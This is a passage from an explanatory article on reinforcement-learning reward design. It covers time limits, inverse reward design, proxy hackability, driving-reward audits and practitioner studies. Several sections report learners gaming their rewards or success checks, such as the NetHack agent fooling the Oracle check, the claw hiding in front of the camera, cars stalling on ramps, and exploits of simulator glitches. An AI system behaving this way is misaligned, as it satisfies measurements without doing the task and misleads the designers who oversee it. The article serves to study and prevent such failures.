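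A robot can also satisfy the limit by standing still. If the rising penalty makes the robot freeze, the collision rate drops to zero, but λ falls by only 0.1 per update. At that rate, it would take 390 updates to undo the increase in λ from ten updates at a 40% collision rate. A designer can reduce the risk of freezing by starting with a loose limit and tightening it as the robot improves.

A multiplier doesn't replace exploration either. Domino, the method that failed in the button-pressing experiment, already uses multipliers to keep each policy's return close to the best found so far. That requirement helps little if the best return so far comes from avoiding the box.

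Hao also points out that these methods usually bound the average number of collisions, not the distance from obstacles. A policy that meets the bound during training may still leave no margin for an obstacle that turns out to be larger than expected. The designer could address this by counting close approaches as well as collisions.

In practice, the multiplier method doesn't always keep a robot within its limits. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) compares ways of limiting how far a simulated four-legged robot tilts while it learns to walk. Without any penalty, the robot broke the limits with an estimated probability of 0.85. It broke them significantly more often with the multiplier method than with the paper's own method, which adjusts the reward weights during training. The experiment tested body tilt, so it is weak evidence of how well a multiplier would limit collisions in navigation.

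### When running out of time is not a real ending

Most training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. If a learner treats this cutoff as a true ending, like an arrival or a crash, the task changes.

Q-learning and many other methods update an estimate using the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When an episode truly ends, no state follows, so they use the reward alone. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that wanders forever has a return of −100, but if the time limit counts as an ending, the update for the last step before it uses only −1. Updates for the same position therefore conflict, depending on how much time was left, and the learned value ends up somewhere in between.

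Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Moving cost 1, staying put cost nothing, and each episode lasted at most three steps. They compared three learners:

- A standard learner treated the time limit as an ending but didn't know how much time was left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.
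- A learner that also received the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed put.
- A learner that kept counting future value at the time limit always headed for the goal worth 50.

Away from the goals, one step in three hit the time limit, so the standard learner included the value of the next cell in its estimates only two times in three. This had the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.66, which made distant goals nearly worthless.

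How to handle a time limit depends on whether the deadline is part of the task. If a delivery must arrive within 180 steps, the robot's state should include the remaining time. If the limit exists only to give the robot varied practice, the learner should keep counting future value when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues note that this relies on good value estimates, so training should start from many different places.

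A real deadline also changes how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tests, a car stuck in a queue has to reach an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward 50% of the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is the better choice, because it succeeds more often and a late arrival earns nothing. With unlimited time and no discounting, staying in the queue always gets the car there safely. A deadline that exists only in training could therefore teach a robot to take risks that have no benefit when it is used.

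The distinction also affects potential-based shaping. Setting the potential to zero at a time limit is correct if the episode truly ends there, but if the learner still counts future value past that point, the potential should keep its usual value.

### Carrying on after a collision

A collision usually ends a training episode, but a robot can be penalized for crashing without being restarted. Wang and colleagues point out that restarting after every crash cuts short the robot's practice around difficult obstacles, especially early in training, when it crashes most. They let the robot continue from where it crashed until it had collided a fixed number of times. Each collision still carried a penalty of 10, and the learner still counted no future reward after it, so later rewards could not offset the penalty. They also left the first step after each crash out of the training data, unless it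 was another collision, because any collision ends the trip in testing and the robot never has to continue from one.

Each version was trained ten times, and any collision in testing counted as a failure. Allowing two collisions per episode instead of one raised the success rate from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one. This reward has no time penalty. If it had one, the incentive to crash early would remain, because training would still treat a collision as the end of all further penalties. To remove that incentive, the designer would have to count the penalties that follow a collision or add the time penalties for the remaining steps to the collision penalty.

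In *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the chance that a collision ends the episode starts low and rises during training as the four-legged robot gets better at reaching its goals. This lets the robot explore early on despite its mistakes. Later, a collision more often brings a penalty and ends the episode early, and the program frequently restarts the robot about two seconds before the crash so that it can try the same obstacle again.

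## Missing terms and measurements that stand in for the goal

A designer can balance every bonus and penalty in a reward and still leave out something that matters. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to drive to a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, so they train a classifier to tell the two apart and write a reward that depends on its output. When the robot comes to a patch of lava, the classifier labels it arbitrarily because it was not trained on lava. The reward for crossing the lava is therefore arbitrary too, and the robot may drive straight in.

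This reward works everywhere the designer had in mind but can fail elsewhere, and the delivery robot's reward has the same problem. If nobody spilled oil in the storeroom during training, the designer probably didn't include a term for oil, so the robot will drive through a spill if that is the shortest route.

### Treating a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should not take its reward literally. What the designer wrote is evidence of what they want, but only for the kind of environment they were thinking about. The method, inverse reward design, has four steps:

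1. The designer supplies the written reward and a model of the environment they wrote it for. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass.
2. The robot works out how it would behave in that environment under the written reward, and records the average features of that behaviour.
3. It considers many other sets of weights that the designer might have intended. A set is more probable if the behaviour from step 2 scores well under it, compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced.
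4. In a new environment, the robot draws a sample of probable weights and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them.

Step 3 assumes that the designer is good but not perfect at writing rewards. If w* is the intended set of weights, the probability that the designer writes w is

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ(w))

where φ(w) is the average features of the behaviour that w produces in the designer's environment, and β sets how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each w*, given the w that the designer wrote.

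Suppose the delivery robot's training room has some carpet but no oil. Two equally short routes lead to the dock, one with no carpet and one with four steps of it. The designer could have written a reward that favours carpet or one that penalises it, and chose the penalty. With β = 5, a designer who wants to deduct 0.2 per carpet step makes this choice 98% of the time, while one who wants to add 0.2 makes it only 2% of the time. If both intentions were equally likely beforehand, the robot can now be 98% sure that it should avoid carpet. Neither route crosses oil, so every weight for oil fits the written reward equally well, and the robot learns nothing about whether to avoid oil.

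Now suppose someone spills oil on the direct route, and going around takes 12 steps instead of 10. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the weight for oil is equally likely to be −5, 0 or +5. These weights average zero, so a robot that maximises its average reward drives through the oil, scoring −1.0 on average instead of −1.2. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because driving through the oil could score −6.0.

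Comparing the designer's choice with every other reward they might have written requires solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first compares the designer's choice with only a sample of those rewards. The second treats the behaviour from step 2 as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

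They also found that taking the worst weights separately at each step was much more reliable than picking one worst set for the whole path. A limited sample of weight sets may not include one that gives every terrain a low enough weight.

### Tests and assumptions

The researchers tested inverse reward design on simulated grids called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for every terrain, including lava, and the method reliably kept it out of the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in testing, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

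A harder version had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, with a different distribution for each terrain, and the designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Inverse reward design still helped the robot avoid lava when the designer fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples. Every method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier for the three known terrains, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The evidence for inverse reward design is therefore weakest when the robot uses a classifier, as it does in the story that motivated the method.

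The method can recover the intended reward only if some weighted sum of the available features comes close to it. If the robot received each terrain as a colour code, there would probably be no such sum. The method also assumes that designers' errors are random rather than systematic, and it has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is slow in large environments. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be useful, such as a new ramp that shortens its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases.

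Mechergui and Sreedharan object that a single intended reward may not exist, as in their example of the mixed-up switches. They propose asking about specific states instead, such as whether the robot must avoid a particular cell. On grids that differed slightly from what the designer believed, this took an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the grid. A simplified form of inverse reward design broke an average of 0.9 to 6 of the designer's expectations. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the simplified form skipped the inference over intended rewards and had no way to include questions.

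### A flat peak and a forgotten joint

A missing term can concern the robot's own movement as well as something new in the environment. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) derives two ways a reward can leave part of that movement uncontrolled and illustrates both with a simulated humanoid. The evidence comes from one author, one simulated robot and one training seed, but the derivations hold more generally.

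One concerns a common reward for following a speed command. When the command is to stand still, the robot receives

exp(−v²/σ²)

where v is its speed and σ sets the width of the curve. The curve is bell-shaped and flat at the top, so small errors cost almost nothing. With σ = 0.5, drifting at 5 centimetres per second loses 1% of the reward, and 20 centimetres per second loses 15%.

Suppose drifting also has a small benefit, perhaps because stepping forward is easier to balance than standing. If the benefit is *a* points for each metre per second, it adds *av* to the reward. The bell curve is flat at *v* = 0, so any positive *a* makes the total reward slope upwards there, and the robot does better by moving. A weak incentive causes only a slow drift. With *a* = 0.1, the reward peaks at about 1.3 centimetres per second, and moving the peak to 20 centimetres per second takes an *a* of nearly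 1.4.

Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. The fix was to subtract a penalty proportional to speed, λ|v|, during those commands. This penalty rises steadily from zero speed, so the reward peaks at standing still again as long as λ is larger than a. With λ = 1.5, the drift fell to between 1 and 4 centimetres per second. The sidewalk robot's closeness reward, which uses terms of the form 1 − tanh(d/σ), doesn't have this fault because it comes to a sharp point at the goal.

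The other derivation concerns a joint that doesn't appear in any term of the reward. The joint's angle may still affect the return slightly, through balance or effort. If turning the joint one way always increases the return a little, the best angle is the joint's physical limit. A penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q is the angle and q₀ the resting angle, prevents this if its slope at the limit is steeper than the benefit per radian. For example, with a benefit of 0.1 per radian and μ = 1, the joint settles about 3 degrees from rest.

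For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit for 100% of steps. Every logged statistic looked better than for the corrected policy, with a total reward of 27.4 instead of 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of episodes instead of 5.3%. The two totals come from different reward functions, so the comparison of falls is more informative. The twist may have helped the robot balance, but a designer who looked only at the logs would not have known that the robot was walking with its body turned sideways.

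Bora corrected this by giving the robot a target waist angle and rewarding it for matching that angle. This reward is also a bell curve, which is nearly flat at its peak, so a small incentive can still pull the waist slightly off target. The waist's average error at the end of each training stage was 3 to 4 degrees, though the flat peak is only one possible cause.

An average can also hide a failure. While the humanoid was learning to lift one leg, the training program made the movement larger whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground. Its hip missed the target by 59 degrees, but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees. If one of the ten joints fails for 30% of the movement, only 3% of its error counts toward the average. If the other joints were perfect, that joint could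 have missed by more than a full turn and the average would still have been below the limit. Bora recommends checking the largest error instead and confirming that the foot has left the ground.

### When leaving something out is safe

A reward that omits a term is a proxy, or stand-in, for the true reward, which would include everything the designer cares about. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. This matches the broad definition of misspecification, except that it refers to the true reward instead of the task.

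Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in the table are the values of the three rooms, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Pair of policies that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone, against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, against kitchen alone |

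So the designer can safely leave out the kitchen, but not both the bedroom and the kitchen. In this example, an omission is harmless if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the least valuable room in the proxy.

Even the safe omission becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of days, has an average return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day has a return of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The worse robot therefore has the higher return under the proxy.

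Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions where the robot may choose its actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the pair's reward times how often the policy visits it, so a slight change in the policy's probabilities changes both returns only slightly.

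In the example, cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen tie under the true reward but not under the proxy. If the attic is skipped one day in a hundred, cleaning the kitchen becomes better under the true reward, but cleaning the attic still has a much higher return under the proxy. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, nor does considering only nearly deterministic ones. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

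For a finite set of policies, such as the delivery robot's tables with one move per cell, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition as a correction to the original theorem. If the counts did lie on one line, every reward would rank the policies in order along it, rank them in reverse, or rate them all equal. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is safe.

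A robot's reward that describes a task narrowly is therefore almost always hackable relative to everything its designer cares about. For example, the delivery reward without a term for oil gives a short route through the oil a higher return than a longer dry one. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy that ignores some relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low. That result assumes that each further increase in a feature brings less benefit and requires giving up more of the others.

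However, a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, because the learner may never come across a pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently. The definition also includes disagreements that hardly matter, such as those involving policies that would be wonderful but have a low proxy return. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is.

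*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under that policy. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the earlier definition. If the base policy for the delivery robot were a person pushing a trolley, a robot that took slightly suboptimal routes would not count as hacking, but one that never arrived would.

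### When a better learner does worse

A learner's capability partly determines whether it finds the gap in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study that used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in highway traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks. Some had the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same concept, and one measured traffic in only part of the road network. They then varied the size of the learner's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

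In one traffic task, the learner controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward depended on average journey time, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that highway traffic could keep moving, which raised the average speed but left their passengers stuck.

When the reward is the average speed of all cars, stopping can earn more than merging. Suppose 19 cars are driving on the highway at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 20 cars end up at 28, the average is 28. If it stays on the ramp at a speed of zero, the average is 28.5.

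As the network grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly, with a sudden change in behaviour. Other increases in capability could also lower the true reward. In the traffic simulation, letting the learner adjust acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In one version of Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true reward.

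Checking whether the two rewards were correlated would have given little warning. They were positively correlated in most cases, and the correlation was higher early in training. Only the merging task had a negative correlation.

More capable learners sometimes did better on the true objective. Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid learner for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some learners, though, found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

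*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In one, a learner had to reach a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon game NetHack, a task at which earlier methods often failed. A new method that used a language model to reward apparent progress recorded a 40% success rate, but the learner had found a way to pass the game's success check without reaching the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, after which other monsters sometimes looked like the Oracle and the check accepted them. Earlier learners had not found this exploit.

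In another account, a learner playing Minecraft found a glitch that rewarded it for making an item it had not made. It had first learned to imitate a broad range of human play. A version that had also trained on the opening minutes of human games, in which players make basic tools properly, did not exploit the glitch. Knowing how to do a task properly can therefore keep a learner from exploiting loopholes, as well as help it find them. These accounts were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how common either outcome is.

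### Faults in sensors and simulators

A reward may describe the right event but rely on a sensor or simulator that registers it incorrectly. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot claw trained to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success, and the robot learned from their choices. The clips showed the scene from a single camera, so the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A task written in logic would have the same weakness if it relied on that camera to detect a grasp.

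A learner can also exploit faults in its simulator. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seeking team learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" on them over the hiding team's walls. They could do this because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiding team learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the play area. Similarly, if a delivery robot's simulator let it pass through the corner of a shelf, the robot could learn a route that is shorter in training but leads to a crash in the real storeroom.

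Even when the simulator works correctly, a measurement may not mean what the designer assumes. Researchers who wanted a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of walking classified them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that this could not be zero. Then they removed the rule that ended an episode when the humanoid's body dropped too low. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. The rule was meant to save training time, but it had also forced the humanoid to stay upright, a requirement the measurement did not include.

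Training on real hardware doesn't remove the problem. In a 2002 experiment, a program evolved electronic circuits that were supposed to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. It tested each circuit for two milliseconds, long enough for only 50 cycles. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers, although an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

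Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, deliberately added faults to the rewards of three simulated robots. A four-legged robot received a false bonus when it hit the ground hard while moving fast, as if its motion sensor had overloaded. A running robot received a false bonus when it moved fast with its front end low, and a robot arm could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 frames. Ordinary learning algorithms exploited these faults.

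The researchers then added a filter to the learner:

1. The learner starts with some experience that contains no false bonuses. For these three robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the faults.
2. When a new reward differs clearly from the learner's prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
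3. It scores both copies using the learner's current estimates of reward. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience.

On all three robots, over ten runs each, the filtered learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Part of the benefit came from the clean starting data. A learner that kept using a reward model fitted to that data matched the one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks (these three and four grid worlds), but failed badly where the model contained errors.

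The filter also had the advantage, in nearly all the experiments, of scoring the two copies with the simulation's true rules, which a real robot would lack. It can't detect a fault that is already in the starting data. The inspection robot earned its reward for facing the target from its first random movements, so Opryshko and colleagues' filter would probably have treated that reward as part of the task and let the robot keep turning back and forth.

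## How designers choose rewards, and how to check them

A designer can find many of the faults described so far before training by comparing the returns for a few outcomes, such as arriving, crashing and standing still. Two studies suggest designers seldom do this. Knox and colleagues reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched practitioners write rewards for a small task with a known measure of success.

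### Nineteen papers on learned driving

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten for close study and wrote to the authors for details that the papers left out.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, rewarding cars for overtaking, staying in the middle of the lane or keeping the steering straight. Good drivers often do these things, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the papers studied closely, eight used shaping. None of them separated the shaping terms from the reward that defined the task, or guaranteed that shaping left the best policy unchanged.

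Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could score both trips with nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the higher return to the trip that ended in a crash.

One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour gained in speed. A car that accelerates to 60 kilometres per hour and crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route earns 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Its total is 501, while a parked car earns 0. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, total collision damage subtracts only 0.00002, the amount the car earns by driving 0.02 millimetres.

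### Kilometres per collision

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. They used the indifference probability p, the chance of success at which setting out and staying parked have the same average return. Since trips differ in length, they converted p into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. The 0.5 is the half trip it drives before crashing.

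One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision, and deducts 0.01 every fifth of a second. A crossing takes about 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, so a success has a return of 0.8 and a crash halfway −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit has a return of −1. This gives

p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

The car would complete about five crossings for each crash, which is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. Under this reward, a car that crashed slightly less often would still score higher by driving than by waiting.

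The other reward was the most cautious of the nine, with an indifference point of about 1 kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far per collision. Under all nine rewards, then, a car could crash more often than these drivers and still score better by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

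The pedestrian reward does no better in the storeroom. If the delivery robot crashes on the fifth of its ten steps, its return is −2.9, compared with −0.84 for standing still and 9.25 for arriving. Attempting the delivery therefore has the same expected return as standing still when the robot crashes about once every 7 metres.

Even a drunk teenager's standard of one collision per 2,000 kilometres means about 100,000 successful crossings per crash. To meet it, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training.

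For these calculations, Knox and colleagues assumed a fast, clean drive up to the moment of the crash, which raises the return for crashing as well as for arriving, and they often had to guess the length of the trip. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. For the intersection reward, a discount factor of 0.99 per step only changes the result from 0.11 to 0.14 kilometres. The human figures are rough too, because they count only collisions reported to the police, and the figure for drunk teenagers multiplies an ordinary crash rate by 37. But these uncertainties are too small to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

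The study describes what the rewards would permit, which may differ from how the trained cars drove. A car can learn to drive carefully even under a lenient reward, especially if its designer kept adjusting the reward until it did.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues turned their questions into eight checks that a designer can apply to any reward. Failing one of the first five indicates a flaw, and failing one of the last three is a warning. The 2021 preprint treated a missing attribute only as a warning, but the journal version counts it as a flaw.

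| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | A racing car earns more for staying in the middle of the track, so it doesn't take the fastest line |
| 2. Wrong order of preference | Crashing halfway has a return of 501 and staying parked has a return of 0 |
| 3. Too much tolerance of risk | Driving beats waiting even for a car that crashes every 150 metres |
| 4. Loopholes a learner can find | A car drives in circles and collects the same progress reward on each lap |
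| 5. Missing attributes | A reward for progress ignores comfort, so the car accelerates and brakes harshly |
| 6. Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the weights until one particular learner drives well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the discount factor or the rule for ending an episode |

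Only one of the ten papers gave its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions in full. As earlier sections showed, changing any of these can change which policy is best, so readers of the other nine could not check the rewards without asking for the missing details.

Even if a reward passes the checks, the designer still has to choose the weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money so that the amounts can be added. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. Other attributes, such as progress toward the destination, are harder to price. If the reward is proportional to progress, a car that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the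 second car, but how much they lose by being dropped off halfway depends on where they were going and why.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the terms or weights until they were satisfied. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward this way.

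Tuning a reward by trial and error can make it work well with one learning algorithm and badly with others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the one used during tuning has an advantage.

To measure the effect, they used a task called Hungry Thirsty. A simulated agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry after any step on which it doesn't eat, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

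Each reward in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number, from −1 to 1, and removed rewards that obviously encouraged the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. They trained a Q-learning agent ten times with each reward and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agent spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them all again.

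They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs, hardly more than chance. Tau was 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5.

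One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. The agent was fed on about 24% of its training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on about 3% with a discount factor of 0.99.

Some of this instability is expected, since a new discount factor can change the best policy. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the agent's estimates and doesn't affect which policy is best. Yet when Booth and colleagues changed only the learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05, tau was still just 0.11, which is stronger evidence that a reward's success depends on the learner.

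They also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards that practitioners had written. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and A2C. With so few rewards, most of these values are hard to distinguish from zero, but strong agreement between the algorithms is unlikely.

All these rankings count performance throughout training, so a reward that takes longer to produce a good policy ranks below one that produces it quickly. The rankings therefore don't show that the best policy under most rewards is wrong.

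### Thirty practitioners

Booth and colleagues next gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. The ten whose agents performed best would earn a $10 bonus.

Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the task metric, which is 1 on each step that the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping. On average they tried about four different rewards.

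To check the final rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each one and measured how long it kept the agent fed. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the same performance as the task metric. In the hardest layout, with the food and water as far apart as possible, only 47% did. The test is strict, since a reward fails even if its best policy falls only slightly short.

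Some rewards failed badly. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should earn 1, being both was worst and should earn −1, and thirst was worse than hunger. P25's final reward gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. This ranks the four conditions reasonably, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

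The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, where the food is nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent is lucky and doesn't become thirsty on the way to the food:

- The nine steps there earn 0.3 each, or 2.7.
- The agent then eats for about ten steps before thirst stops it. Nine of these earn 1 and the last earns −0.35, for a total of 8.65.
- The nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, cost 9.
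- The first drink earns 0.3.

The whole trip takes 29 steps and earns 2.65 if the agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty. An agent that stays at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7, or about 4.9 if it is thirsty on one step in ten. The average trip earns less than 2.65, because the agent becomes thirsty before reaching the food about 61% of the time. Under the task metric, a trip without thirst would earn 10, while staying at the water would earn nothing.

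Participant P25 had scored each condition by how good it seemed, without considering how often the agent could collect that score. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants thought this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Participant P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The reward function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

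Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, abandoned a reward that kept one algorithm's agent fed on about 14% of its training steps and chose one that kept it fed on 0.1%.

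The 68% comes from a lenient test. An earlier reward had to beat the final one by only two percentage points of training time, with any of the three algorithms, regardless of which one the participant had chosen. The study also covers a single task in a tiny grid, and most of the participants were students who had an hour to work. Professional designers have more time, but their rewards usually contain many more than four numbers, and the designers often lack an agreed task metric for checking those rewards.

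Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge the results by the first. They also suggest trying reward machines, which represent the reward as an automaton and may give designers more structure.

### Comparing a reward with human rankings

The comparison between crashing and staying parked uses one pair of trips. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend it to many pairs. A person who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, and a program ranks the same set by return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the Kendall's tau between the two rankings:

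(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In their driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, with an average return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

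The coefficient can be high despite a dangerous error, because it counts every pair equally. Swapping any two neighbours in this ranking gives 0.67, whether the mistake makes the car slightly slow or gives it a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A designer should therefore check which pairs disagree as well as the score.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same place and never end. This is useful because a measure that changed with shaping would give different scores to rewards with the same best policy.

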